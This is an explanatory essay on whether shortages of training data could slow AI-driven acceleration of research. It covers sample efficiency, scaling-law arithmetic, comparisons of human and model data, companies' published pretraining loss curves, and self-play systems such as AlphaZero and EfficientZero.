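# Data scarcity as a brake on AI-driven acceleration of research

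## What would it mean for data to slow AI-driven research?

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence, data scarcity means a shortage of the examples and test results that AI systems learn from. Some researchers expect it to limit how much AI can speed up science and engineering, particularly research on AI itself.

That research already relies on AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. It found that the leading companies use their own best models, often before releasing them to the public, to help build better ones. Participants disagreed about where this leads. Some expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and others expected slower progress that levels off while AI still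 falls short of people in some important areas. They discussed data as a possible obstacle, along with computing power and tasks that are hard to automate.

### How a current model gets its skills

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers an enormous body of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text held back from training.

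Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power and data. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and four smaller ones on about 22 trillion (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Some of that text was synthetic, meaning that a model generated it. The team's software produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

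A pretrained model continues text, so developers next train it to do what users ask by having it imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. For a task with many steps, a useful demonstration is a trajectory, which records all the steps taken and not just the finished product. Human experts write some demonstrations, but other models now write a great many. To teach its model to work at a computer's command line, NVIDIA (2026), in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 do command-line tasks and collected about 370,000 of the resulting conversations.

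In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task without being shown how to do it. A verifier, which is an automatic check such as a test suite or a proof checker, scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights towards the attempts that scored well. An RL environment is the software that holds the tasks and the scoring rule. Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical environment as a copy of a software project, frozen at a point where some of its tests fail, with tools to edit and run the code. The model tries to fix the bug, and the verifier runs the tests again. RL is called self-play when the system sets its own games or problems, as a chess program does when it plays against itself.

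So RL consumes tasks whose results can be checked, plus a lot of computing for the attempts. The tasks must also be the right difficulty. Common RL algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always solves. Some of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. Demonstrations can help a model reach that success rate. In the pilot experiment of *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model could not learn the task from reward alone over a short horizon, while demonstrations took it nearly to the top of the benchmark.

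*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released all the training data for its models, so anyone can count what each stage used. The larger model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase, then on about 2.25 million demonstrations, 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally about 105,000 RL tasks. The number of RL tasks is small because the model generates the rest of the material itself. Its attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and generating them took about five times as much compute as training on them.

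Real training recipes are messier than this sequence. The K2 Team trained its largest model on trajectories before RL began, and on a last round of demonstrations afterwards to repair weaknesses that RL had left.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still learn from its input while it works, for example from a manual or from the error message its last attempt produced. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the material remains in the input.

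### Learning from less data and learning with less computing

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are very sample-efficient. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer.

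Most measurements of progress in AI software track compute efficiency, which is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects several, including OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The paper treats a study of how much data game-playing systems need as a measurement of something other than compute efficiency.

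Compute efficiency can improve without any improvement in sample efficiency. Two of the K2 Team's models are an example. Both were trained on the same data, but one uses only about a seventh as many weights per token as the other. It therefore needs much less arithmetic per token, yet it scores nearly as well.

A falling token count can also overstate gains in sample efficiency. Olmo 3 performed nearly as well as Qwen 3, a Chinese model of similar size, with about a sixth of the training tokens. But its training data included worked reasoning that Qwen models had written, so some of the reduction came from better data.

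### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought researcher Tom Davidson sorts data shortages into three kinds in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and credits the scheme to Herbie Bradley.

Data quantity is how much there is of a kind of data the developer already has. A company that owns ten thousand coding environments and wants fifty thousand more of the same difficulty is short of quantity.

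Data quality is the level of skill shown in the work that the data records. The same company might have plenty of records of undergraduates setting up machine-learning experiments but want records of first-rate researchers doing it. Davidson calls the best data that can be drawn from human experts and the things they have made the "human-quality ceiling". Data above that ceiling can't be collected from humans, so AI would have to construct it.

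Data coverage refers to which skills appear in the data at all. Davidson's example from AI research is research taste, meaning skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Code is abundant, but far less data shows people exercising taste. Published papers are a poor source of such data. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL for language models, Verma (2026) complains that papers leave out the failures. A model would need to see those failures to learn when to abandon an idea.

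Shortages of quality, quantity and coverage need different remedies. Removing bad examples raises average quality but doesn't improve coverage. Generating variations on existing tasks adds quantity, but a skill missing from the original tasks will probably be missing from the variations too.

### Few examples and slow feedback

Toner and colleagues distinguish a lack of examples from a long wait for results, two problems that people often confuse. Besides sample efficiency, they discuss serial experimentation. In many fields, even the best experts have to see the result of one trial before they can design the next. Four tasks show how the two problems can occur separately or together.

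| Task | Examples to learn from | Wait for a result | Clarity of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in code that has tests | Very many | Usually seconds or minutes | Tests pass or fail |
| Tuning a small training run | Fewer, but easy to make | Minutes or hours | A score |
| Choosing a year's research direction | Few, mostly unrecorded | A year or more | Open to dispute |
| Designing a new chip process | Mostly private to a few firms | Weeks or months per trial | Measurable |

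Bug-fixing is the easy case because public code repositories hold huge numbers of past repairs, which AI developers can turn into training tasks in bulk. In *No Second Run*, SII and Xinxu AI (2026) ran models on 220,000 proposed code changes and obtained more than 100 billion tokens of verified trajectories.

A model tuning a small training run has fewer examples to copy, but this hardly matters because it can produce its own. A run on a single chip can finish in minutes and return a score, so the model can try a setting, record the result and try another.

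Choosing a research direction provides few examples to learn from and no quick results. A research leader who makes one such choice a year makes perhaps thirty in a career and seldom learns what the rejected options would have yielded. As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for this level of work.

People at a few manufacturers have experience with a new chip process, but it is confined to their memories and private records. Each trial also has to be run in a factory.

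A more sample-efficient learner would speed up the chip process only up to a point. If the work requires *n* trials, each lasting a time *t* and depending on the one before, it takes at least *n* × *t*. Ten three-month trials take two and a half years. A better learner might need only five, but those would still take fifteen months. Reducing the time further would require a faster laboratory or a simulation good enough to replace some of the trials.

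Some AI research is also slow. A full pretraining run at the frontier takes months and hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, and SII and Xinxu AI point out that most projects have the resources for only one at full length. The run is meant to produce a model that will respond well to later training, which no single score can measure.

Slow feedback is also different from a long task. Researchers measure a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. A programmer may need a week to write software whose tests run in a minute, so a long task can still have fast feedback.

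### When a shortage could bite

The boldest forecasts for AI-driven research involve a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, without needing more hardware. Forethought's 2025 report describes this as a feedback loop. Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, it finds better algorithms, training methods and data. The next models are then better researchers, or need less computing power so that more of them can run on the same chips, and they find further improvements. Progress speeds up if the models' growing ability outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

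Scarce compute limits how many experiments and training runs a company can carry out, since each one uses more chip time. Researchers can reuse the same data across experiments, but a shortage of data limits what a model can learn from those runs.

Davidson divides the future into three periods, and data could run short in any of them. The first lasts until AI matches human AI researchers, by which he means that a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its people. Until then, the most likely gap is in coverage, because nobody has recorded some parts of a researcher's job.

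During the software intelligence explosion, the gap in training data shifts to the techniques AI has just invented. Today's models learned current techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people. When AI invents a replacement, no such material exists for it yet, and AI may be worse at using the new technique than it was at using the old one. Davidson calls this loss of skill a paradigm tax.

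In the last period, AI spreads to other work, from accountancy to chip-making. Toner and colleagues describe a possible shortage at that stage of "last-mile" data, the large volumes of real-world records specific to each task. AI companies are much better placed to collect records of AI research than records of other work.

### The objection and the optimists' answer

Sceptics argue that much of the data AI would need does not exist yet and will take a long time to make. AI research requires many skills that people learn through experience, from designing experiments to running large computing clusters, and they have never written down much of what they know. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, gave Transformer the example of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Even if every employee wore a camera, narrated the job and answered an AI's questions, Reed expects that developers would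 need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments for AI developers, said that there are also only so many top specialists to hire. Sceptics add that models cannot simply generate the missing data, because a model cannot faithfully imitate messy real-world work that it does not understand, and it will not understand that work until it has the data.

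Optimists reply that this assumes AI will keep using today's learning methods. In Davidson's account, AI that excels at AI research would look for a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person's. Human learning shows that such an algorithm is possible. The AI could search for it using digital tasks, which give results quickly. The AlphaZero learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network it trained on chess cannot play Go. An algorithm discovered in a data centre should likewise work in law or medicine, and would then need no more examples of a job than a human trainee gets. Within AI research, companies can observe their own systems' failures and write demonstrations, tests and environments to address them. Davidson accepts that data shortages could delay AI that matches human researchers, and expects them to slow the software intelligence explosion after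 that, but not to stop it from accelerating.

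## How much data do AI systems need, and is the amount falling?

Language models train on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls close to a million times as much.

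The estimate of 200 million words by age 18 is about right if a person takes in words during every waking hour. Sixteen hours a day for 18 years is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words at 2,000 words an hour. Babies and solitary people take in fewer, so the estimate is probably a bit high. The ratio of a million is the top of a wide range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total, and a model would need 200 trillion to reach a million times. The K2 Team's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as much text as an eighteen-year-old has taken in. An English word averages slightly more than one token, which hardly changes these ratios.

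People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel guesses that counting this would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would make the gap look much smaller.

| What counts as human data | Total by age 18 | Gap to a model with 10 trillion tokens | Gap to a model with 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | 200 million | 50,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
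| All the senses, low estimate | 10 billion | 1,000 times | 20,000 times |
| All the senses, high estimate | 200 billion | 50 times | 1,000 times |

A strict comparison in the lower two rows would also count the images and video that models train on, which would widen the gap again.

Patel doesn't think the gap prevents AI from doing ordinary office work. It would be impractical for every human programmer to read all public code repositories before writing a program, but a model has to do it only once, and its developer can then run it in billions of sessions. This works for common tasks, because developers can collect or make examples of them in bulk, but less well for research, where people regularly meet problems that nobody has solved before.

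### Would a much larger model need less data?

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, or weights. Larger models learn more from each token, so current models might need more data than people do simply because they are smaller than the brain.

A formula from 2022 makes it possible to check. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted an equation to their pretraining losses. People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the researchers built using their results:

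L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A and B are constants, and the published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the terms for size and data are added, a bigger model shrinks A/N^α but leaves B/D^β unchanged.

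Suppose a developer starts with the best mix of size and data for a given computing budget. Training takes computation in proportion to N × D, so the developer can afford 1% more parameters by giving up about 1% of the tokens. The extra parameters lower the size term by α percent, and the missing tokens raise the data term by β percent. At the best mix these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

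The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term alone can be as large as both terms were before, and the model reaches the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published exponents, an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82 to the power 3.57), which Patel rounds to ten. A model 20 times larger, with one parameter for each synapse in a brain, would need about 4.5 times less.

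The result doesn't depend much on the exact exponents. If both exponents were 0.35, the saving would be about 7-fold. With α at 0.34, the saving could not exceed e^(1/α), or about 19-fold, however small β was. An 8.5-fold saving reduces a 50,000-fold gap to about 6,000-fold.

The choice of starting model matters more. Developers usually train a smaller model on more data than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put this overtraining at up to 100 times. A model with a tenth of the recommended parameters and ten times the recommended tokens has 100 times as many tokens per parameter for the same computation. Most of its avoidable loss comes from being too small, so by the same formula, unlimited parameters would cut its data needs about 200-fold. Part of that saving only reverses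 the decision to use a small model, and the estimate applies the formula to rather extreme cases. It would still leave a gap of 250 to 5,000 times on Patel's count of words.

The formula also treats all tokens as equally useful. The DeepMind models mostly saw each piece of text once, whereas a person can reread a difficult page. The formula predicts average error on text, not how many attempts a trained model needs to learn a new skill. Most importantly, it describes one family of models and one way of training them. A different learning algorithm could have different constants or follow a different equation. The calculation is therefore good evidence that larger models alone won't close the gap, but it doesn't show what a new algorithm could do.

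### Is the comparison fair?

Some researchers think the gap is mostly an illusion. In statistics, a prior is what a learner assumes before seeing any data, and a learner with a good prior needs few examples. A teenager in a first driving lesson already knows that cars are solid, that children run into roads and that other drivers have intentions, whereas a new neural network starts with random weights. In these researchers' view, the comparison is therefore between a learner that has already done most of its learning and one that hasn't started.

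Video games provide some evidence that prior knowledge helps people learn from little data. People learn a new game quickly when its ladders look like ladders and its enemies look dangerous. When experimenters redraw the game to remove these clues but keep the same rules, people learn much more slowly. A learning system programmed with human-like assumptions about objects, physics and goals learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people do. Even without such built-in assumptions, the game-playing system EfficientZero learned Atari games from about two hours of play each.

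One possible source of the human prior is evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to work on brains. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but each of its three billion base pairs carries two bits, so it would fit into about 750 megabytes. A frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution could instead have found good settings for a learning process, such as what the brain treats as success and failure, and left most of the learning to each person's lifetime.

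The genome may still contribute a lot, because a short instruction can replace a lot of data. For example, a few lines of code can make an image-recognition network treat a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right corner, so the network doesn't have to learn this from thousands of pictures. Nobody knows how many such shortcuts the genome contains.

The other candidate is childhood experience. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees that it's unfair to compare 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data and ignore the rest of the teenager's life. He proposes a comparison that includes it, in which any existing general-purpose learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours of driving with little instruction. Byrnes argues that no current algorithm would end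 up driving as well as a person. If one could, he reasons, a company would have done this already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

Defenders of the argument from priors reply that the computer in a car can run only a fairly small model, and small models need more data. They find it plausible that a far larger system could learn to drive as well as a person from a couple of years of varied driving experience, though they admit that some algorithmic ideas are still missing.

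Blind and deafblind people are a better test of how much sensory data matters. Byrnes estimates that sight and hearing supply more than 99.5% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, though he warns that how to count it is controversial. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. If all the senses supply 200 billion tokens, the remaining 0.5% is a billion, and the gap to a model trained on 10 trillion tokens is back up to a factor of 10,000. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading manage with far fewer than 200 million words. His point about deaf people is less convincing, because signed conversation also counts as language data.

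So priors probably explain some of the gap, and perhaps most of it for particular games, but taking in a lot of sensory data doesn't seem to be what makes people intelligent. For research, the important comparison is between an educated person and a model that has finished pretraining, since both have a great deal of knowledge to build on. Patel thinks the gap remains here too. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while AI developers hire large numbers of experts to teach a pretrained model a single skill. That is a fair description of learning that changes a model's weights, but in-context learning needs far fewer examples.

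### What has driven progress since 2019?

If models are becoming better learners, they should need less data to reach a given level of skill. Most available measurements track compute efficiency rather than data efficiency.

Patel and Han wanted to know how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a published model recipe, which included the network's design and training settings. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, and the 2025 one was OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The text changed even more than the recipes did. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. UltraFineWeb, one of the collections available by 2025, drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a separate model to pick out the text most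 likely to improve a language model.

Patel and Han then trained combinations of recipes and collections, such as an old recipe on new data, with several computing budgets. They compared the results on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because the training collections differed and so they couldn't use loss on a fixed text. At a budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations, six years of better data had cut the computation needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better models had cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so good data helped an old recipe about as much as a new one. Adding the two effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

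Together these gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data contributed about 1.5-fold a year and models about 1.2-fold.

The experiment is small. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. That limit is ten million times Patel and Han's largest budget. They point out that small models have little capacity, so it helps to choose their training text selectively. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to train on it dozens of times, which gives worse results.

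Patel and Han also think that their 3.7-fold figure undervalues work on models. Much of that work made large training runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long. These benefits don't show up in an experiment with tiny runs. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic data. If it turned out not to help much, they write, the main source of progress in pretraining would stall, because the internet isn't producing enough new text and a fixed collection can only be improved so far. They add that they have no particular reason to expect this.

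A review in Epoch AI's newsletter, which covers a wider range of evidence, measures software progress by gains in the compute efficiency of training, whether from algorithms or data. Published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The reviewer's best guess, which also includes later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

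Patel and Han's estimate of 1.9-fold is just below that range. They left out reinforcement learning and other later training, which may account for much of the difference. Some improvements to algorithms also save more computation in larger runs. But the higher estimates also have weaknesses. Companies rarely publish how much computing they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. One of the reviewer's earlier papers assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

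The reviewer also agrees that much of the progress comes from data. Tenfold progress every year would mean a millionfold improvement in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the designs of the two models don't look different enough to explain that. Better data could explain more of it. An early example was DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its performance with about 3% of the training computation. However, the reviewer isn't sure that this explanation fits the measured rates, because some studies tried to exclude models of this kind and still found very fast progress.

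Patel argues more indirectly for the importance of data. Open models lag only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. A competitor can collect training data by asking a closed model questions, but can't discover its architecture or training settings that way. If secret techniques were responsible for most progress, Patel argues, catching up would take longer. Employees who change companies and researchers who publish their methods could also explain some of the lag being so short.

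None of this measures sample efficiency directly. When Patel and Han replaced a 2019 collection with a 2025 one, the model did better because the data was better, not because it had become a faster learner. Their figure for models is closer to a measure of sample efficiency, but it too counts computation, which a recipe can save by needing fewer parameters, fewer tokens or both. If the 3.7-fold saving was split evenly between parameters and tokens, the number of tokens needed fell by a factor of about 1.9 in six years. At that pace, closing even a 50,000-fold gap would take about a century.

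That extrapolation is not very reliable, because web text was plentiful and chips were expensive throughout those six years, so researchers had little reason to use less data.

### Training with fixed data and plenty of computing

Some researchers have now set out to train models on less data. They fix the amount of text, put no limit on computation, and see how good a model they can train.

The simplest method is to train the model on the same text again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes through a collection were nearly as useful as the same amount of new text. Each pass after that added less, until further passes didn't help. A model trained on the same pages too many times starts to memorise them and does worse on pages it wasn't trained on.

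In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University looked for ways round this problem using only 200 million tokens of training data. With standard settings, adding passes over the data and parameters eventually made the model worse. They then increased weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls the weights towards zero and so makes memorising harder. At the best setting, about 30 times stronger than usual, performance kept improving as models got larger.

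Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. The models in such an ensemble make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Kim and colleagues extrapolated the trends to unlimited model size and ensemble size, and estimated that all their methods together would match the standard approach with 5.17 times less data. A single model an eighth of the ensemble's size, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. When they gave an existing model further training on mathematical text, their methods needed about 17 times less data than ordinary training.

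In 2026, the company Q Labs started NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest in which entrants trained models on 100 million tokens with no limit on computing. Within weeks, an ensemble of large models matched a standard model trained on about a billion tokens, ten times as many.

These are real gains in sample efficiency, because the model learns more from the same text. They also came quickly and from fairly simple techniques. It's harder to say how much data they would save at the frontier. Kim and colleagues' trends suggest that the savings would persist with more data, but 200 million tokens is about a hundred-thousandth of what frontier developers use, and nobody could afford to train ten copies of today's largest model on many passes through the whole web. One also can't multiply these savings by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula, because the method already uses larger models.

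By coincidence, Patel estimates that a person also hears and reads 200 million tokens by adulthood. With every technique Kim and colleagues tried, a model trained on that much text performs like a standard model trained on about a billion tokens. It is still far less capable than current models, let alone an adult.

A five- or tenfold saving in data would help most where there is too little data. A developer with a fixed stock of good mathematical text could get as much from that text as from a much larger stock. The saving would help less with gaps in coverage, because rereading a collection of papers won't reveal the failed experiments that the papers left out.

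### The companies' loss curves

Until late 2026, outsiders had little idea whether pretraining at the leading companies was still improving. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. Tracking how well models predict is therefore central to understanding progress.

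The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that one calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a test text, then averaging over all tokens. A model that predicted every token perfectly would score zero.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model that began to produce major results in mathematics scored about 0.76. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40% and the later model 47%.

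The improvement has sped up. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the slower pace and about one year at the faster pace.

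*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to larger pretraining runs rather than to OpenAI's models suddenly becoming much better learners. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then finished a model code-named Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming together. By then the company also had much more computing power than it had been using for pretraining, so it could follow with larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks this should be the default explanation.

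The timing fits gw's explanation. If gw is right, much of the recent speed comes from catching up, and the average over the whole period is more informative than the recent rate. From GPT-4 in early 2023 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, about twice METR's slower rate and a quarter of its faster one.

The measurement could also explain some of the pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so a better model can appear not to have improved. That could hide some improvement during the flat years, but a change made in 2024 can't explain a fall that began in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an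 artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

The test set also comes from OpenAI's own code. A model that has trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, will predict the test set better without being a better learner in general. Raschka cites choosing how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could change the loss by altering the tokenizer, the training data or the training objective.

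Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer published on 4 December, adds a little evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because the companies measure loss on different data and in different units. Anthropic's curve also falls, and it ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 describes a large drop in loss for the November model and a clear jump in capability over Anthropic's best released model.

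OpenAI's two lost years can't explain a drop at Anthropic, but one model is weak evidence of a lasting change in pace. McCandlish's statement about computing is perhaps more interesting. If Anthropic could advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations per model, much of the improvement must have come from better algorithms and better data. We can't tell from his statement how much each contributed.

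Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. The gains came mostly from training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability.

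OpenAI's loss starts falling about seven times as fast in 2026, but two broad measures of capability show no such break, so for now the faster fall doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. The Swedish site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens as they work.

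Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. Measuring sample efficiency would require plotting them against the number of training tokens, with the text held fixed. A company could do this by training models with its 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 recipes on the same collection of text and counting how many tokens each needs to reach the same loss.

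## What can AI learn from self-play and automatic checks?

An inefficient learner can still become very good if it can make its own practice material. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing any human games.

### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it with a loop:

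1. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game. Before each move it explores 800 lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that lead to promising positions, or that it has hardly tried yet.
2. It counts how often the search tried each move, and picks its move in proportion to those counts.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's counts, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
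5. The improved network plays the next games.

In symbols, step 4 minimises (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that stops the weights from growing too large. The actual result is z, and v is the network's estimate of it. π is the share of the search that went to each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move.

The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Once the network has learned to predict those moves, the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games never become too easy or too hard.

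After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better chess than Stockfish, a champion chess program. The fully trained version, which had played 44 million training games in nine hours, lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. A professional who played five games a day would need about 24,000 years to play 44 million. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 processors to play the training games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network on them, so most of the hardware produced data.

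AlphaZero relied on conditions that are rare outside games. It had the exact rules, so it could calculate the position each move would lead to. Trying a move took very little computation because the game was a short computer program. Each game also ended with an unambiguous result. The new chip process from the first section has a measurable result, but it doesn't have exact rules, and trials are expensive.

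A more complicated game can require much more practice. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated about 18 years' worth of human games. It then played 13,300 years' worth against versions of itself before reaching Grandmaster, the top league, according to a LessWrong essay that Byrnes answered. A person can become competitive in well under a year. A simulator can run thousands of games at once and faster than real time. A laboratory can't do this, and a thousand robots working day and night would need about 13 years to collect 13,300 years of experience.

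What AlphaZero learned was also narrow, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

A system that doesn't know the rules can try to learn them. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a system for playing Atari video games that starts with only the picture on the screen and the score. One part compresses the picture into a list of numbers that describes the state of the game. Another part predicts how those numbers and the score will change after each possible action. EfficientZero then searches through these predictions, much as AlphaZero searches through legal moves. It also revisits its old games with its improved model and learns from them again.

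An earlier system, MuZero, also worked this way but needed a lot of play. It learned how a game worked mainly from the score, and a score that rarely changes carries little information. Ye and colleagues' system, EfficientZero, also compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the next picture, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from after each real action.

After about two hours of play per game, EfficientZero's average score was 194% of a human player's, and its median score was 109%, so a few games with very high scores pulled up the average. DQN, an older system that doesn't learn a model of the game, needed 500 times as much play to do about as well. A later version, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), raised the average to 243% and the median to 129% with the same amount of play. It still does badly at games where a player must explore for a long time before scoring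 any points.

Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, practising only inside its own model of the game. It learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of an action even when only 100 of those hours showed which keys the player had pressed.

Byrnes doesn't think such results make AI as sample-efficient as people. Even if AlphaZero needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules of chess and could play the other 40 million internally, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. He thinks people don't secretly do anything similar, because someone replaying a game in their head isn't paying attention to much else. Their imagined experience therefore replaces some real experience instead of adding to the total.

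This is a good objection to the claim that EfficientZero learns like a person, but it matters less for the question of delay. A company with plenty of chips and little data doesn't care whether its model learns as people do, and Byrnes agrees that these methods are useful in that situation.

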